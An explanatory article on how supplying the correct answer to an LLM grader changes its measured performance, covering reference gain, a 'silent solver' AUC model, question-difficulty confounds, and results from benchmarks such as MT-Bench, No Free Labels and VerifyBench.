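# Giving a Language Model the Correct Answer as a Test Condition: What It Shows About Solving and Checking

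## What it means to give a model the correct answer

Researchers who test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often run a model twice on the same task, once as usual and once with the correct answer added to its input. They treat the difference between the two scores as evidence about what the model lacks. Many of these tests concern grading. Having people grade free-form answers is slow and costs money, so benchmark builders use a language model for much of the grading and need to know how far to trust its grades.

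In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 an arithmetic question and two wrong answers to compare, $115 and $295. The question was how much Benjamin pays in total for five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The subtotals are $100, $90 and $90, so he pays $280. GPT-4 calculated all three subtotals correctly, but added them up to $295 and judged the second answer accurate. When it was given the same question without the answers, it replied $280.

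If the prompt also includes the correct answer, $280, the grader no longer needs to do any arithmetic and only has to notice that neither 115 nor 295 matches it. Zheng and colleagues reported results with an answer included only as a total over ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 graded each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time, and a failure meant that it called a wrong answer correct. It failed in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when it had an answer to compare against. When told to solve the question first and then grade, it still failed in 6 of 20, and it often copied a mistake from the answers it was grading into its own working.

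The test used only ten questions, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The result is odd because Zheng and colleagues took the helpful answer from a separate GPT-4 run, not from an answer key. The model could therefore already produce everything in the extra line.

In tests of this kind the answer under judgement is the *candidate*, and the model that judges it is the *grader*. In the *blind condition* the grader receives the question and the candidate. In the *reference condition* it also receives a *reference*, which may be the correct final answer, a full solution or a marking scheme. The *reference gain* is the change in the grader's measured performance between the two:

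reference gain = performance in the reference condition − performance in the blind condition

Performance can mean accuracy, agreement with human markers or something else, as long as both conditions use the same measure. GPT-4 avoided the error in 6 of 20 cases without an answer in the prompt and in 17 of 20 with one, a gain of 55 percentage points.

Benchmark builders still compare grading with and without a reference answer. *L2-Bench* (2026), which measures how well models handle tasks in second-language education, tested four versions of its grader. Two include an expert's reference answer in the prompt, and two omit that part. Within each pair, one version gives its verdict immediately and the other reasons first, so the reference gain can be measured separately for each style of grading.

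### Ablation, and the same idea in reverse

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributed. Allen Newell took the word from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Andrew Ng's Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, illustrate the method with an imagined spam filter. A plain version scores 94 percent, and a version with half a dozen additions scores 99.9 percent. Ng removes the additions one at a time. The score falls most, from 98.9 to 95 percent, when he removes the features that parse the email's text, so those features account for most of the improvement.

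When evaluators supply the answer, they give the model a perfect version of something it would otherwise have had to produce, rather than taking something out.

Engineers did this long before language models. Ng's slides describe an invented face-recognition system that removes the background, finds the face, marks out the eyes, nose and mouth, and passes the result to a classifier that names the person. The system is right 85 percent of the time. To find the bottleneck, Ng substitutes the true output for each stage and measures the accuracy. Perfect background removal raises it only to 85.1 percent, so that stage isn't worth a month of work. A perfect face detector brings it to 91 percent and perfect eye segmentation to 95, so Ng recommends working on those two stages. The nose and mouth add a point each, and the true output of the final classifier brings the accuracy to 100 percent.

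The same reasoning works on a single mistake. *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng's draft book for practitioners, considers a system in which a detector draws a box around a cat and a classifier names the breed. If the classifier still names the wrong breed when given a perfect box, the classifier is at fault; otherwise, the detector is. If 90 out of 100 errors trace back to the detector, the developers should focus on improving it.

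A language model doesn't have separate stages like these, whose outputs can be replaced one at a time. When Ng replaces the face detector's output with a better one, the later stages still have their own work to do. Someone who tests a grader can only add text to the prompt, and can't be sure which parts of the work that text makes unnecessary. In the last step of the face-recognition example, accuracy reaches 100 percent because the classifier's output is the person's name, so supplying the correct output supplies the final answer, however good or bad the classifier is. Whether a correct answer in a grader's prompt resembles a perfect face detector or a perfect final label depends on what the grader still has to do.

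### Who receives the answer, and in what form

A *solver*, like a grader, can receive help. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) altered problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, then gave the opening of an expert's solution to models that had failed on the altered versions. This helped substantially when only the variable names had changed, but did little when the mathematical setting had changed and the plan of the proof had stayed the same. A third possible recipient is a *corrector*, a model that gets back its own earlier attempt with some information about it.

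The information comes in several forms, which differ greatly in how much they reveal. The table applies each one to the candidate "$295".

| Form | Bookstore example | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | "$280" | A grader compares two figures. A solver who must show the working still has to find it. |
| Reference solution | "100 + 90 + 90 = 280" | A grader lines the candidate's steps up with these, and judges any step that has no counterpart. |
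| Marking scheme | "One point per subtotal, one for the sum" | A grader looks for each item in the candidate and awards the points. |
| Right-or-wrong label | "$295 is wrong" | A corrector finds the mistake and repairs it. A grader has nothing left to do, since the label is the verdict. |
| Location of the error | "The final addition is wrong" | A corrector redoes that step. |

A prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a reference answer in the simplest way. The grader must accept a candidate only if its final answer means the same as the reference, must ignore any reasoning, and must not use outside knowledge. A student who reached the correct answer of $280 through two errors that cancel out would pass.

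A full solution gives the grader more to compare a candidate answer against, but only if the candidate takes the same approach. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), graders scored answers to mathematical questions on a three-point scale, then scored them again with reference solutions. The design still allowed other valid approaches. This is fair to the candidates, but it makes the scores harder to interpret, because a grader who sees a different approach must still judge the reasoning largely unaided.

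A marking scheme can let a grader check an answer without being able to solve the problem. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, gives its grader the question, the reference answer, the marking scheme and the candidate answer. By default it withholds the images that the question is about, so the grader cannot work out the answer from them. The criteria are written so that a grader can check them against the reference answer, which counts as the truth in any disagreement. For each criterion, the grader decides whether the candidate answer asserts what it should.

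How much a right-or-wrong label reveals depends on the question. A "wrong" label on the bookstore problem rules out only one sum of money, but on a yes-or-no question it reveals the correct answer.

### Generating, verifying, choosing and matching

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines four tasks that people don't distinguish in everyday talk of "answering" and "checking". For a given question, A is the set of all correct answers, which may have one member or many.

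- Generating is producing some member of A from the question alone: "What did Benjamin pay?"
- Verifying is deciding whether a given response belongs to A: "Did he pay $295?"
- Choosing (they call it discrimination) is picking out the correct answer from a list that contains one: "Did he pay $115, $280 or $295?"
- Matching is deciding whether a response is equivalent to a correct answer that somebody has supplied: "He paid $280. Does 'two hundred and eighty dollars' agree with that?"

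A model that could verify perfectly could also choose perfectly, by testing each option in turn. A model that could choose perfectly would not necessarily verify perfectly, because it could rely on the guarantee that one option is right, which is missing when it is given a single answer. Where a question has only one correct answer, a perfect generator could also verify, by solving the question and comparing its answer with the one given. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a blind grader this way, as implicitly solving the question again.

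Chandak and colleagues compared choosing, verifying and generating by running Qwen models of several sizes on MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question, and on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The models scored significantly higher on choosing than on the other tasks. Scores for verifying and generating were close, and the smaller models were worse at verifying. Part of the gap between choosing and verifying comes from the scoring rule. A model got credit for verifying only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one, each in a separate query. With ten options, a model that judged each option correctly 95 percent of the time, independently, would pass only about 60 percent of the questions.

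Matching is usually the easiest of the four when the answer is a number or a short phrase, but for other tasks it can be harder than verifying. Suppose the task is to draw any network of points and lines that contains a loop. A checker can verify a drawing by finding a loop in it, but to match it against a single reference drawing, the checker has to work out whether the two networks have the same structure. Even then, a mismatch doesn't show that the drawing is wrong, because countless other networks would also be correct. Proofs can be hard to match too, because it may take expertise to tell whether two of them are the same argument.

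### The usual inference and its weak point

Suppose a grader does badly in the blind condition and well in the reference condition. The natural reading is that the model can check work perfectly well and only fails to solve: once somebody else takes care of the solving, its skill at checking comes through. Hao and colleagues rely on a related premise when they defend the process that produced their altered problems. Every model call in it, they argue, checks a presented proof against a known answer, and this is strictly easier than solving the problem from scratch. (They did not leave it at that. Five model judges had to accept each rewritten problem unanimously, twice in a row, and people audited a tenth of the accepted ones.)

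The premise may well be true, but the inference also assumes that the grader is still checking the response once it has the correct answer, when it may instead be comparing two answers. A blind grader sees only the question and a response, so it has to verify the response. If it is also given the correct answer, it can look for a match, which, as Chandak and colleagues point out, it can do without knowing how to solve the question.

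One of their examples is a physics question about the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference answer is 0 J/K. Google's Gemma 3 model answered 2.89 J/K, which is correct for the gas alone. But the total includes the surroundings, which lose as much entropy as the gas gains. A grader without the reference answer has to notice this, while a grader with it only has to see that 2.89 is not 0.

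When a grader is given the correct answer, its instructions often change too. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) prints two sets of instructions for one grader of factual answers. Without the correct answer, the grader rates from 1 to 5 how truthful the candidate answer is and how well it avoids misleading the reader. With the correct answer, it is told to judge only how consistent the candidate is with the reference. If its scores improve, the cause could be the new information, the new task, or both. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) likewise has its grader determine which of two outputs shows "closer similarity to the reference". This is sensible prompting for someone who only wants good grading, but it becomes a problem when someone reads the result as a measure of how well the model checks answers.

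The two skills have different standards of perfection. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines a verdict as a function of the question, the reference and the candidate, and holds that an ideal grader follows the reference it receives. If the reference is faulty, an ideal grader will therefore mark correct candidates wrong, but an ideal verifier would not. When the reference is correct, the two skills cannot be told apart from the verdicts alone. For example, a grader that redoes Benjamin's sum and a grader that only compares two numbers will both reject $295.

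## What the difference between the two conditions measures, in theory

A reference gain is the difference between a grader's scores with and without the correct answer, so its meaning depends on how the grader works without the answer. A blind grader may look for mistakes in the candidate's work, or it may work out its own answer and compare it with the candidate's. We can't tell from theory which method a particular grader uses, but we can work out what scores each would produce and whether those scores would distinguish the two methods.

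### When a solver can serve as a checker

Chandak and colleagues compare the difficulty of generating, verifying, choosing and matching by imagining an oracle for each task, a device that performs that task without error. One task is at least as hard as another if its oracle could also be used to perform the other task.

How generating an answer compares with verifying one depends on how many correct answers the question has. If it has exactly one, a generation oracle, which produces correct answers, can also be used to verify a candidate by checking whether the candidate matches its output. If that answer can be written in several forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, a matching oracle decides whether the candidate and the output are equivalent.

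Someone with only a verification oracle can also find a correct answer, but slowly. They have to submit possible answers one at a time until the oracle accepts one, and the number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Chandak and colleagues conclude that generating is harder than verifying here, assuming that P ≠ NP, the widely held conjecture that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve.

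When a problem has many correct answers, being able to solve it does not imply being able to check answers to it. If the task is to name an odd number, the solver might produce 7 when the candidate is 9. A checker that accepts only answers matching the solver's would reject 9, although dividing it by two would show that it is correct.

A task is also easier to solve when it has more correct answers. Chandak and colleagues compare this to throwing darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may be no easier to trace. If a tenth of all possible answers are correct, guessing at random and checking each guess with a verification oracle takes ten tries on average. They also consider the task of producing two networks with different structures. This is easy, because one network can have three lines and the other four, but deciding whether two given networks differ in structure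 can take far more work. Solving can therefore be harder or easier than checking, depending on the task.

The reasoning so far applies only to devices that never err. If a language model solves 60 percent of the questions and checks each proposed answer by comparing it with its own, its mistakes in solving will affect its verdicts, and we can calculate by how much.

### A grader that solves in silence

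*Competence, Not Accuracy* makes that calculation for questions with a single correct answer. It makes three assumptions about a blind grader:

- The grader privately works out its own answer, which is right with probability *c*, whether or not the candidate is right. In practice *c* is the grader's *solve accuracy*, the share of questions it answers correctly when it works alone.
- When the grader's answer is wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the *k* − 1 wrong answers, where *k* is the number of possible answers.
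- The grader accepts the candidate if the two answers agree and rejects it otherwise.

A grader of this kind compares the candidate's answer with its own and doesn't look for errors in the candidate's reasoning. It accepts a right candidate exactly when its own answer is right, which happens with probability *c*. It accepts a wrong candidate only when it gives the same wrong answer. Its own answer is wrong with probability 1 − *c* and, if wrong, matches the candidate's with probability 1/(*k* − 1), so it accepts a wrong candidate with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1).

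The measure of performance is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a grader scores a randomly drawn right candidate above a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count as half, and 0.5 is chance. Let *a* be the share of right candidates that the grader accepts and *b* the share of wrong ones. The grader orders a pair correctly if it accepts the right candidate and rejects the wrong one, and it ties if it accepts both or rejects both. So

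AUC = *a*(1 − *b*) + ½[*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] = ½(1 + *a* − *b*)

For a grader that only accepts or rejects, this is the same as its accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong candidates. Putting in the two probabilities gives

AUC = ½ + (*ck* − 1)/(2(*k* − 1))

With free text, the number of possible answers is practically unlimited, so two independent mistakes almost never coincide and the AUC approaches (1 + *c*)/2. The table shows how a grader that solves 60 percent of questions scores in several formats. The last column shows how far each score falls short of perfect.

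| Possible answers | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | AUC | Distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 60% | 13.3% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 60% | 4.4% | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Free text | 60% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The grader does better than chance exactly when *ck* − 1 is positive, that is, when *c* > 1/*k*. On a four-option question this threshold is 25 percent, the accuracy of blind guessing. A grader at that level accepts 25 percent of right candidates and 25 percent of wrong ones (a third of the 75 percent of cases in which its own answer is wrong), so its verdict carries no information. Random noise in the scores moves the AUC toward 0.5 but never past it.

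The assumption about evenly spread mistakes is the least realistic of the three. Language models learn from similar text and fall for similar wrong answers. *Competence, Not Accuracy* allows for this by replacing the second probability with a rate ρ, the share of wrong candidates whose mistake the grader also makes:

AUC = ½(1 + *c* − ρ)

The AUC falls as the grader and candidate share more mistakes, so the original formula gives an upper limit for a grader that shares at least as many mistakes with the candidate as chance would produce. Solving with accuracy above 1/*k* no longer guarantees an AUC above chance. If the grader and candidate make the same mistake at least as often as the grader is right, the AUC is at chance or below.

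*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often. For the grader in the table, using 60 percent instead of 33 percent in the formula raises ρ from 0.13 to 0.24 and lowers the AUC on four-option questions from 0.73 to 0.68. The break-even solve accuracy rises from 25 to 37.5 percent. Both results assume that the grader fails no more often on questions the candidate got wrong than on the others. It probably does, which would lower the AUC and raise the break-even accuracy further.

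Kim and colleagues also built something very close to the silent solver, using one model's answers as the key for marking all the others. Each key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that produced it, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever the key itself was wrong. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in graders that gave their own verdicts. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

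### What the correct answer adds

*Competence, Not Accuracy* leaves graders with a reference aside, but one further step extends its formula to them. If the grader matches perfectly, it accepts every right candidate and no wrong one, and its AUC is 1. Subtracting the blind AUC gives

reference gain = 1 − AUC = *k*(1 − *c*)/(2(*k* − 1))

The last column of the table shows the gain from giving the grader the correct answer. For a silent solver, this gain depends only on its solve accuracy and the number of possible answers. A gain of 0.20 in free text means that the grader fails to solve 40 percent of the questions, which the evaluator could have learned by asking it the questions. A silent solver has no skill at checking apart from its solving, so a large gain does not support the usual inference that the model checks well and is only bad at solving.

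Comparing gains across benchmarks is also risky. The grader in the table gains twice as much on yes-or-no questions as on free text, even though its ability is the same on both. Mistakes that the grader shares with the candidate's author similarly distort the comparison. They change the gain to ½(1 − *c* + ρ), so a grader closely related to the author will seem to benefit more from the correct answer than an unrelated grader that solves equally well.

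*Competence, Not Accuracy* limits its model to single-answer tasks that a grader judges without a marking scheme or outside evidence. It concedes that even on these tasks a quick local check is sometimes enough, such as looking at the units, trying a boundary condition or testing one step of a proof, and that verification is then easier than the model implies. This is a large concession, because an evaluator can't tell from the two scores alone whether a grader relies on such checks.

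Two hypothetical graders each mark 100 free-text candidates, 50 right and 50 wrong. Grader A is a silent solver that solves 60 percent of the questions correctly. It accepts 30 of the right candidates and rejects the other 20, whose questions it got wrong. It also rejects all 50 wrong candidates, because its own wrong answers never match theirs. Grader B can't solve any of the questions. It checks only the units and rejects, for example, a speed given in kilograms. This catches 30 of the 50 wrong candidates, and B accepts everything else. Both graders make 80 correct decisions. When they receive the correct answers, both score 100 percent, so each gains 20 points.

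A grades only by solving and B only by checking, yet they have the same blind score, reference score and gain. *Competence, Not Accuracy* also inverts its formula to estimate solve accuracy from grading alone. For free-text answers, the estimate is 2 × AUC − 1, which gives 60 percent for both A and B. This is correct for A, but B's actual solve accuracy is zero.

The two graders would perform differently on other sets of questions and candidates. On harder questions, of which A solves only 20 percent, its AUC would drop to 0.60, while B's would stay at 0.80 as long as the same share of wrong candidates had impossible units. If the candidates' author learned to get units right, B would fall to chance and A would be unaffected. The two are equally accurate only when half the candidates are right. Among 1,000 candidates of which 100 are right, A makes 960 correct decisions and B makes 640, so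 giving them the correct answers would raise accuracy by 4 percentage points for A and 36 for B. Reporting acceptance of right candidates and rejection of wrong ones separately would reveal the difference between the graders, as would asking both to solve the questions.

A gain of zero is just as ambiguous. The grader may have already known the answer, in which case its blind score is near perfect and leaves no room for improvement. If the blind score is mediocre, the grader may have ignored the reference and relied on its own answer, or the reference may have no bearing on the candidates' mistakes. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found an example of the last case in news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that a grader flags and the share of sound items that it doesn't flag. The grader scored 0.565 without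 help and 0.552 with a correct reference summary. An article has many acceptable summaries, and a candidate can contain an error in a detail that the reference summary never mentions. On a collection of claims labeled against their sources, giving graders the source text raised their scores from below 0.59 to above 0.77.

### How question difficulty distorts the score

So far we have assumed that every question is equally hard. Real test sets mix easy and hard questions, which can raise a blind grader's AUC even if the grader gets no better at judging individual answers.

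Pooling candidates from easy and hard questions can make a grader seem much better at recognizing right answers than it is on a typical question. For example, a grader that solves silently might get 90 percent of easy free-text questions right and 10 percent of hard ones. It grades 100 candidates for the easy questions, 90 of them right, and 100 for the hard ones, 10 of them right. It accepts 81 of the right answers to easy questions, one of the right answers to hard ones, and no wrong answers. Its AUC is 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.55 on the hard ones, an average of 0.75. When all 200 candidates are pooled, it has accepted 82 of the 100 right answers, and its AUC is 0.91. The pooled figure is higher because most of the right candidates come from questions the grader can also solve.

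A score can even have a high AUC without depending on the responses at all. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are right, and all ten receive a score of 1. One response to the second is right, and all ten receive a score of 0. The AUC over all 20 responses is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5 because every response has the same score.

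Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two components. Let λ be the share of right-wrong pairs in which both candidates answer the same question. Then

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between questions)

In the example with 20 responses, only 18 of the 100 right-wrong pairs come from the same question. The other 82 compare an answer to one question with an answer to the other, and the scores order 81 of them correctly. If a test has only one candidate per question, λ is zero and the pooled AUC compares only answers to different questions. Even a high AUC then can't by itself show that the grader distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

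A score can separate correct from incorrect attempts well without using anything from the attempt being scored. Bulut scored each of 192,315 attempts at mathematics problems by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, and this score reached an AUC of 0.873. The same method reached 0.917 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options.

The remedy is to compare right and wrong candidates only when they answer the same question. *Competence, Not Accuracy* proves that its formula still holds for this measure, the *within-question AUC*, with *c* now an average weighted toward questions with more right-wrong pairs. Anything that shifts all the scores for a question equally, such as an impression that it is easy, cancels out. In the example with 200 candidates, a perfect matcher's reference gain would be 0.09 on the pooled measure and 0.25 within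 questions. The pooled gain is smaller because pooling inflates the blind grader's AUC, so it understates what the correct answer contributes.

### How the model did when tested

*Competence, Not Accuracy* tested its formula on answers that Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, gave during runs of SkillOpt. SkillOpt is a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps a rewrite only if it raises the score on questions with known answers. Claude Sonnet, a larger model, graded the answers blind, and SkillOpt did not use those grades to choose rewrites. In an early version of the test, the grader saw only the letter of the chosen option, and it wrongly appeared unable to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The final version included the option's text.

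On the pooled measure, Sonnet scored 0.457 on research mathematics and 0.855 on factual questions. Within questions, it scored 0.489 and 0.735. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore accounted for 0.12 of the pooled factual score, and the mathematics score was at chance on both measures. GPQA-Diamond had one answer per question, so it has only a pooled score. The next table shows these results, and some with Haiku as the grader, alongside the ceilings that the formula gives.

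| Questions | Grader | Solve accuracy | Ceiling | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 (within questions) |
| Factual, free text | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 (within questions) |
| Factual, free text | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 (within questions) |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4 options | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 (pooled) |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4 options | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 (pooled) |

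Four of the five results are below their ceilings. The fifth, Haiku on GPQA-Diamond, is 0.10 above, so Haiku graded better than its solving should allow. *Competence, Not Accuracy* offers two explanations. The figure is pooled, so difficulty may have inflated it. Haiku may also solve better while grading than alone, because it can build on the candidate's reasoning. The paper mistakenly suggests that a solve accuracy of 0.66 while grading would raise the ceiling enough. An accuracy of 0.66 gives a ceiling of only 0.773, and the formula requires an accuracy of 0.69. A third explanation is that Haiku noticed some mistakes without solving the questions, as Grader B does.

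Staying below a ceiling is also an easy test to pass, since even a grader that tossed a coin would stay below every ceiling in the table. The factual questions are more informative, because Haiku solved more of them than Sonnet but graded worse. If only solving ability mattered, Haiku would have graded better. Shared mistakes might explain this, since Haiku was grading answers by a Haiku model, but Haiku would have to repeat the candidate's mistake in about 37 percent of the cases where the candidate was wrong. The basic model sets that figure at zero for free-text answers.

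The result also depends on how one measures solve accuracy. Sonnet got 84.0 percent of GPQA-Diamond right counting only the questions it answered, and 62.6 percent counting runs that ended without an answer as failures. It got 54.7 percent on similar but newer questions, which it was less likely to have seen in training. These figures give ceilings of 0.89, 0.75 and 0.70. The observed AUC was 0.735, so Sonnet passes with the first two and fails with the last, although here too the observed figure is pooled.

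Results from four models by other developers fit the broad pattern. On mathematics, the models solved between 8 and 21 percent of the problems and had pooled AUCs between 0.31 and 0.57. On factual questions, they solved between 33 and 80 percent and had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.80. The most useful comparison is within DeepSeek-V4-flash, which had an AUC of 0.76 on GPQA-Diamond, where it solved 73 percent of the questions, and 0.31 on mathematics, where it solved 8 percent. The exact formula fits less well. Two of the smaller models, DeepSeek-8B and Qwen-7B, had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.77 on factual questions, above the ceilings of about 0.68 and 0.67 implied by their solve accuracies. A correction for difficulty as large as Sonnet's would bring both below their ceilings, but it can't be calculated because the experimenters did not keep the individual scores.

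The kinds of mistakes graders make help show whether they silently solve the problem themselves. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that they do. Graders in that study wrote out their own solutions for comparison, and on hard problems 39.1 percent of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in that solution. But a silent solver grading free text should err by rejecting right answers when its own answer is wrong, and should almost never accept a wrong one. Chandak and colleagues found instead that when DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded free-text answers blind, more than 80 percent of their errors were acceptances of wrong answers.

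The graders may have accepted wrong answers because of shared mistakes, or because a well-written wrong answer convinced them. In either case, the correct answer helps these graders mainly by leading them to reject wrong candidates they would have accepted. In the free-text version of the model, it can help only by leading the grader to accept right candidates it would have rejected.

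## Grading short answers with and without the correct answer

The experiments on short answers began with a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, where supplying an answer cut GPT-4's grading failures on mathematics from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. The answers being graded came from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, and GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 showed a similar weakness as graders. Newer models have long since replaced all five, so only the pattern still matters.

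GPT-4 had written the supplied answers itself, and some were wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 GPT-4 solutions that serve as references for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, the benchmark Zheng's group had built, and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One solution gives the area of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, because GPT-4 lost a minus sign. The area is 3, so a grader that relied on this reference would mark a correct answer wrong.

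### When the grader can't answer the question

Krumdick and colleagues corrected these references by hand and then asked whether a model that fails a question can still grade other models' answers to it. They combined the 40 corrected questions with 160 new ones on business and finance, which had worked solutions by experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers dropped the 13 percent of responses that received no clear verdict from the markers.

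Five of the six models then acted as graders. Each graded with no reference, with a reference it had generated itself, and with the human reference. The measure is Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the grader agrees with the human markers, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. κ is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is complete. In one version of the test, the grader had to pick the more correct of two responses, exactly one of which was right. In this version *p*ₑ is about a half, so a κ of 0.30 means the grader picked the right response about 65 percent of the time. The table gives κ for this version, split by whether the grader had answered the question correctly when it was a candidate.

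| Grader | Its own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
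| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every grader did much worse on questions it had itself answered incorrectly, and Phi 4 did no better than chance on them. The human reference made up most of the difference, while a reference the grader wrote itself did not help at all. An overall average can hide this when most of the grades are for questions the grader could answer. GPT-4o, for example, correctly answered 75 percent of the corrected MT-Bench questions and 68 percent of the finance questions.

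So far, these results fit a silent solver, the grader that works out its own answer and compares. The results for questions the graders had answered correctly fit less well. A silent solver already has the answer to these questions and should gain nothing from a reference, but GPT-4o rose from 0.78 to 0.92 and Yi from 0.31 to 0.77. Much of the gain required no outside information, since references the models wrote themselves account for 0.21 of Phi 4's 0.24 gain and 0.08 of GPT-4o's 0.14. As with the bookstore question, a model can know how to produce the answer but not use it in grading unless the answer is in the prompt.

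The split is imprecise because each model answered each question only once. A question that a model solves half the time may land in either row, and the model may fail it later while grading. The questions a grader fails are also the harder ones, where mistakes may be more difficult to spot by any method, so low blind agreement on them doesn't prove that the missing answer was the only cause.

### A weak grader with a good reference

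Krumdick and colleagues also had the graders judge one response at a time. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the human markers at a κ of 0.24 without a reference answer and 0.63 with the human references. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, agreed less closely than this, at 0.52, when it used references it had written itself, which could be wrong. With a second set of prompts, the last two figures were almost the same, at 0.63 and 0.53.

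The advantage doesn't carry over to pairs of responses, where the two scored 0.85 and 0.86 on F1, a measure that accounts for both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections. In single grading, GPT-4o with the human references scored 0.68, higher than either of the other models, so ability still matters to some extent.

Who wrote the reference also matters little. When the experimenters used only those GPT-4o answers that people had judged correct, human-written references lost most of their advantage.

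Kumar and colleagues found a similar reversal when they gave graders source text instead of the correct answer. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved passages and in which people marked the errors. The most capable grader scored an F1 of 0.217 at finding those errors when it saw only the answer, while a mid-tier grader scored 0.336 when it also saw the passages. The three graders differed in price by a factor of 10 to 17.

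The human markers in *No Free Labels* had the reference when they graded, and were told to treat it as correct even if they found an error in it. This affects all of the paper's agreement figures, because a grader given the reference uses the same document as the markers, while a blind grader has to predict their verdicts without seeing it.

A reference answer can help a grader by settling a question of convention. One finance question asks for the loan-to-value ratio of a class of securities worth $183.16 million, backed by property appraised at $550.75 million. The reference reduces the appraised value by $20.35 million, which the lender must retain, and arrives at 34.5 percent. A grader that divides by the full appraised value gets 33.3 percent and would reject answers that the markers accepted. Giving it the reference would fix this by showing which convention to follow, without adding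 any financial knowledge it lacked.

The markers also had to fail a response if its intermediate steps disagreed with the reference, even when the final answer matched. A grader therefore had to compare more than final answers to agree with the markers. But the reference included the steps, so a grader could find a bad step by comparing it with a good one. The gain from providing the reference doesn't show whether a grader could have found the same error without it.

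### A benchmark for graders that hold the answer

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of grader that developers use to train reasoning models, which rewards a response if it agrees with a known answer. They drew questions from 41 sources and kept those whose answer is a number, an expression, a choice from a list or a short text, leaving out proofs and open-ended questions. The set has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response, so guessing scores 50 percent.

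With the reference answer in the prompt, Qwen3-32B scored 95.8 percent and GPT-4o 93.2. Qwen3-4B, with an eighth of the parameters of Qwen3-32B, scored 92.0. Larger models did not always score higher. Llama 3.1 8B scored 73 percent, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 81. Llama 3.2 1B scored 44 percent, worse than guessing. Matching an answer to a reference takes some ability, but by 2025 some models well below the frontier had enough to do it well.

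Without the reference, Llama 4 Scout fell from 90.0 to 74.0 percent, a reference gain of 16 points. The silent-solver formula assumed a grader that matches perfectly, and Scout doesn't. Blind, it was 26 points short of a perfect score, and with the reference it was still 10 points short. In general,

reference gain = blind error rate − error rate with the reference

A grader that is bad at comparing short answers with the correct answer will improve only a little when given it. Someone who sees only this small improvement could wrongly conclude that the grader hardly needs the correct answer.

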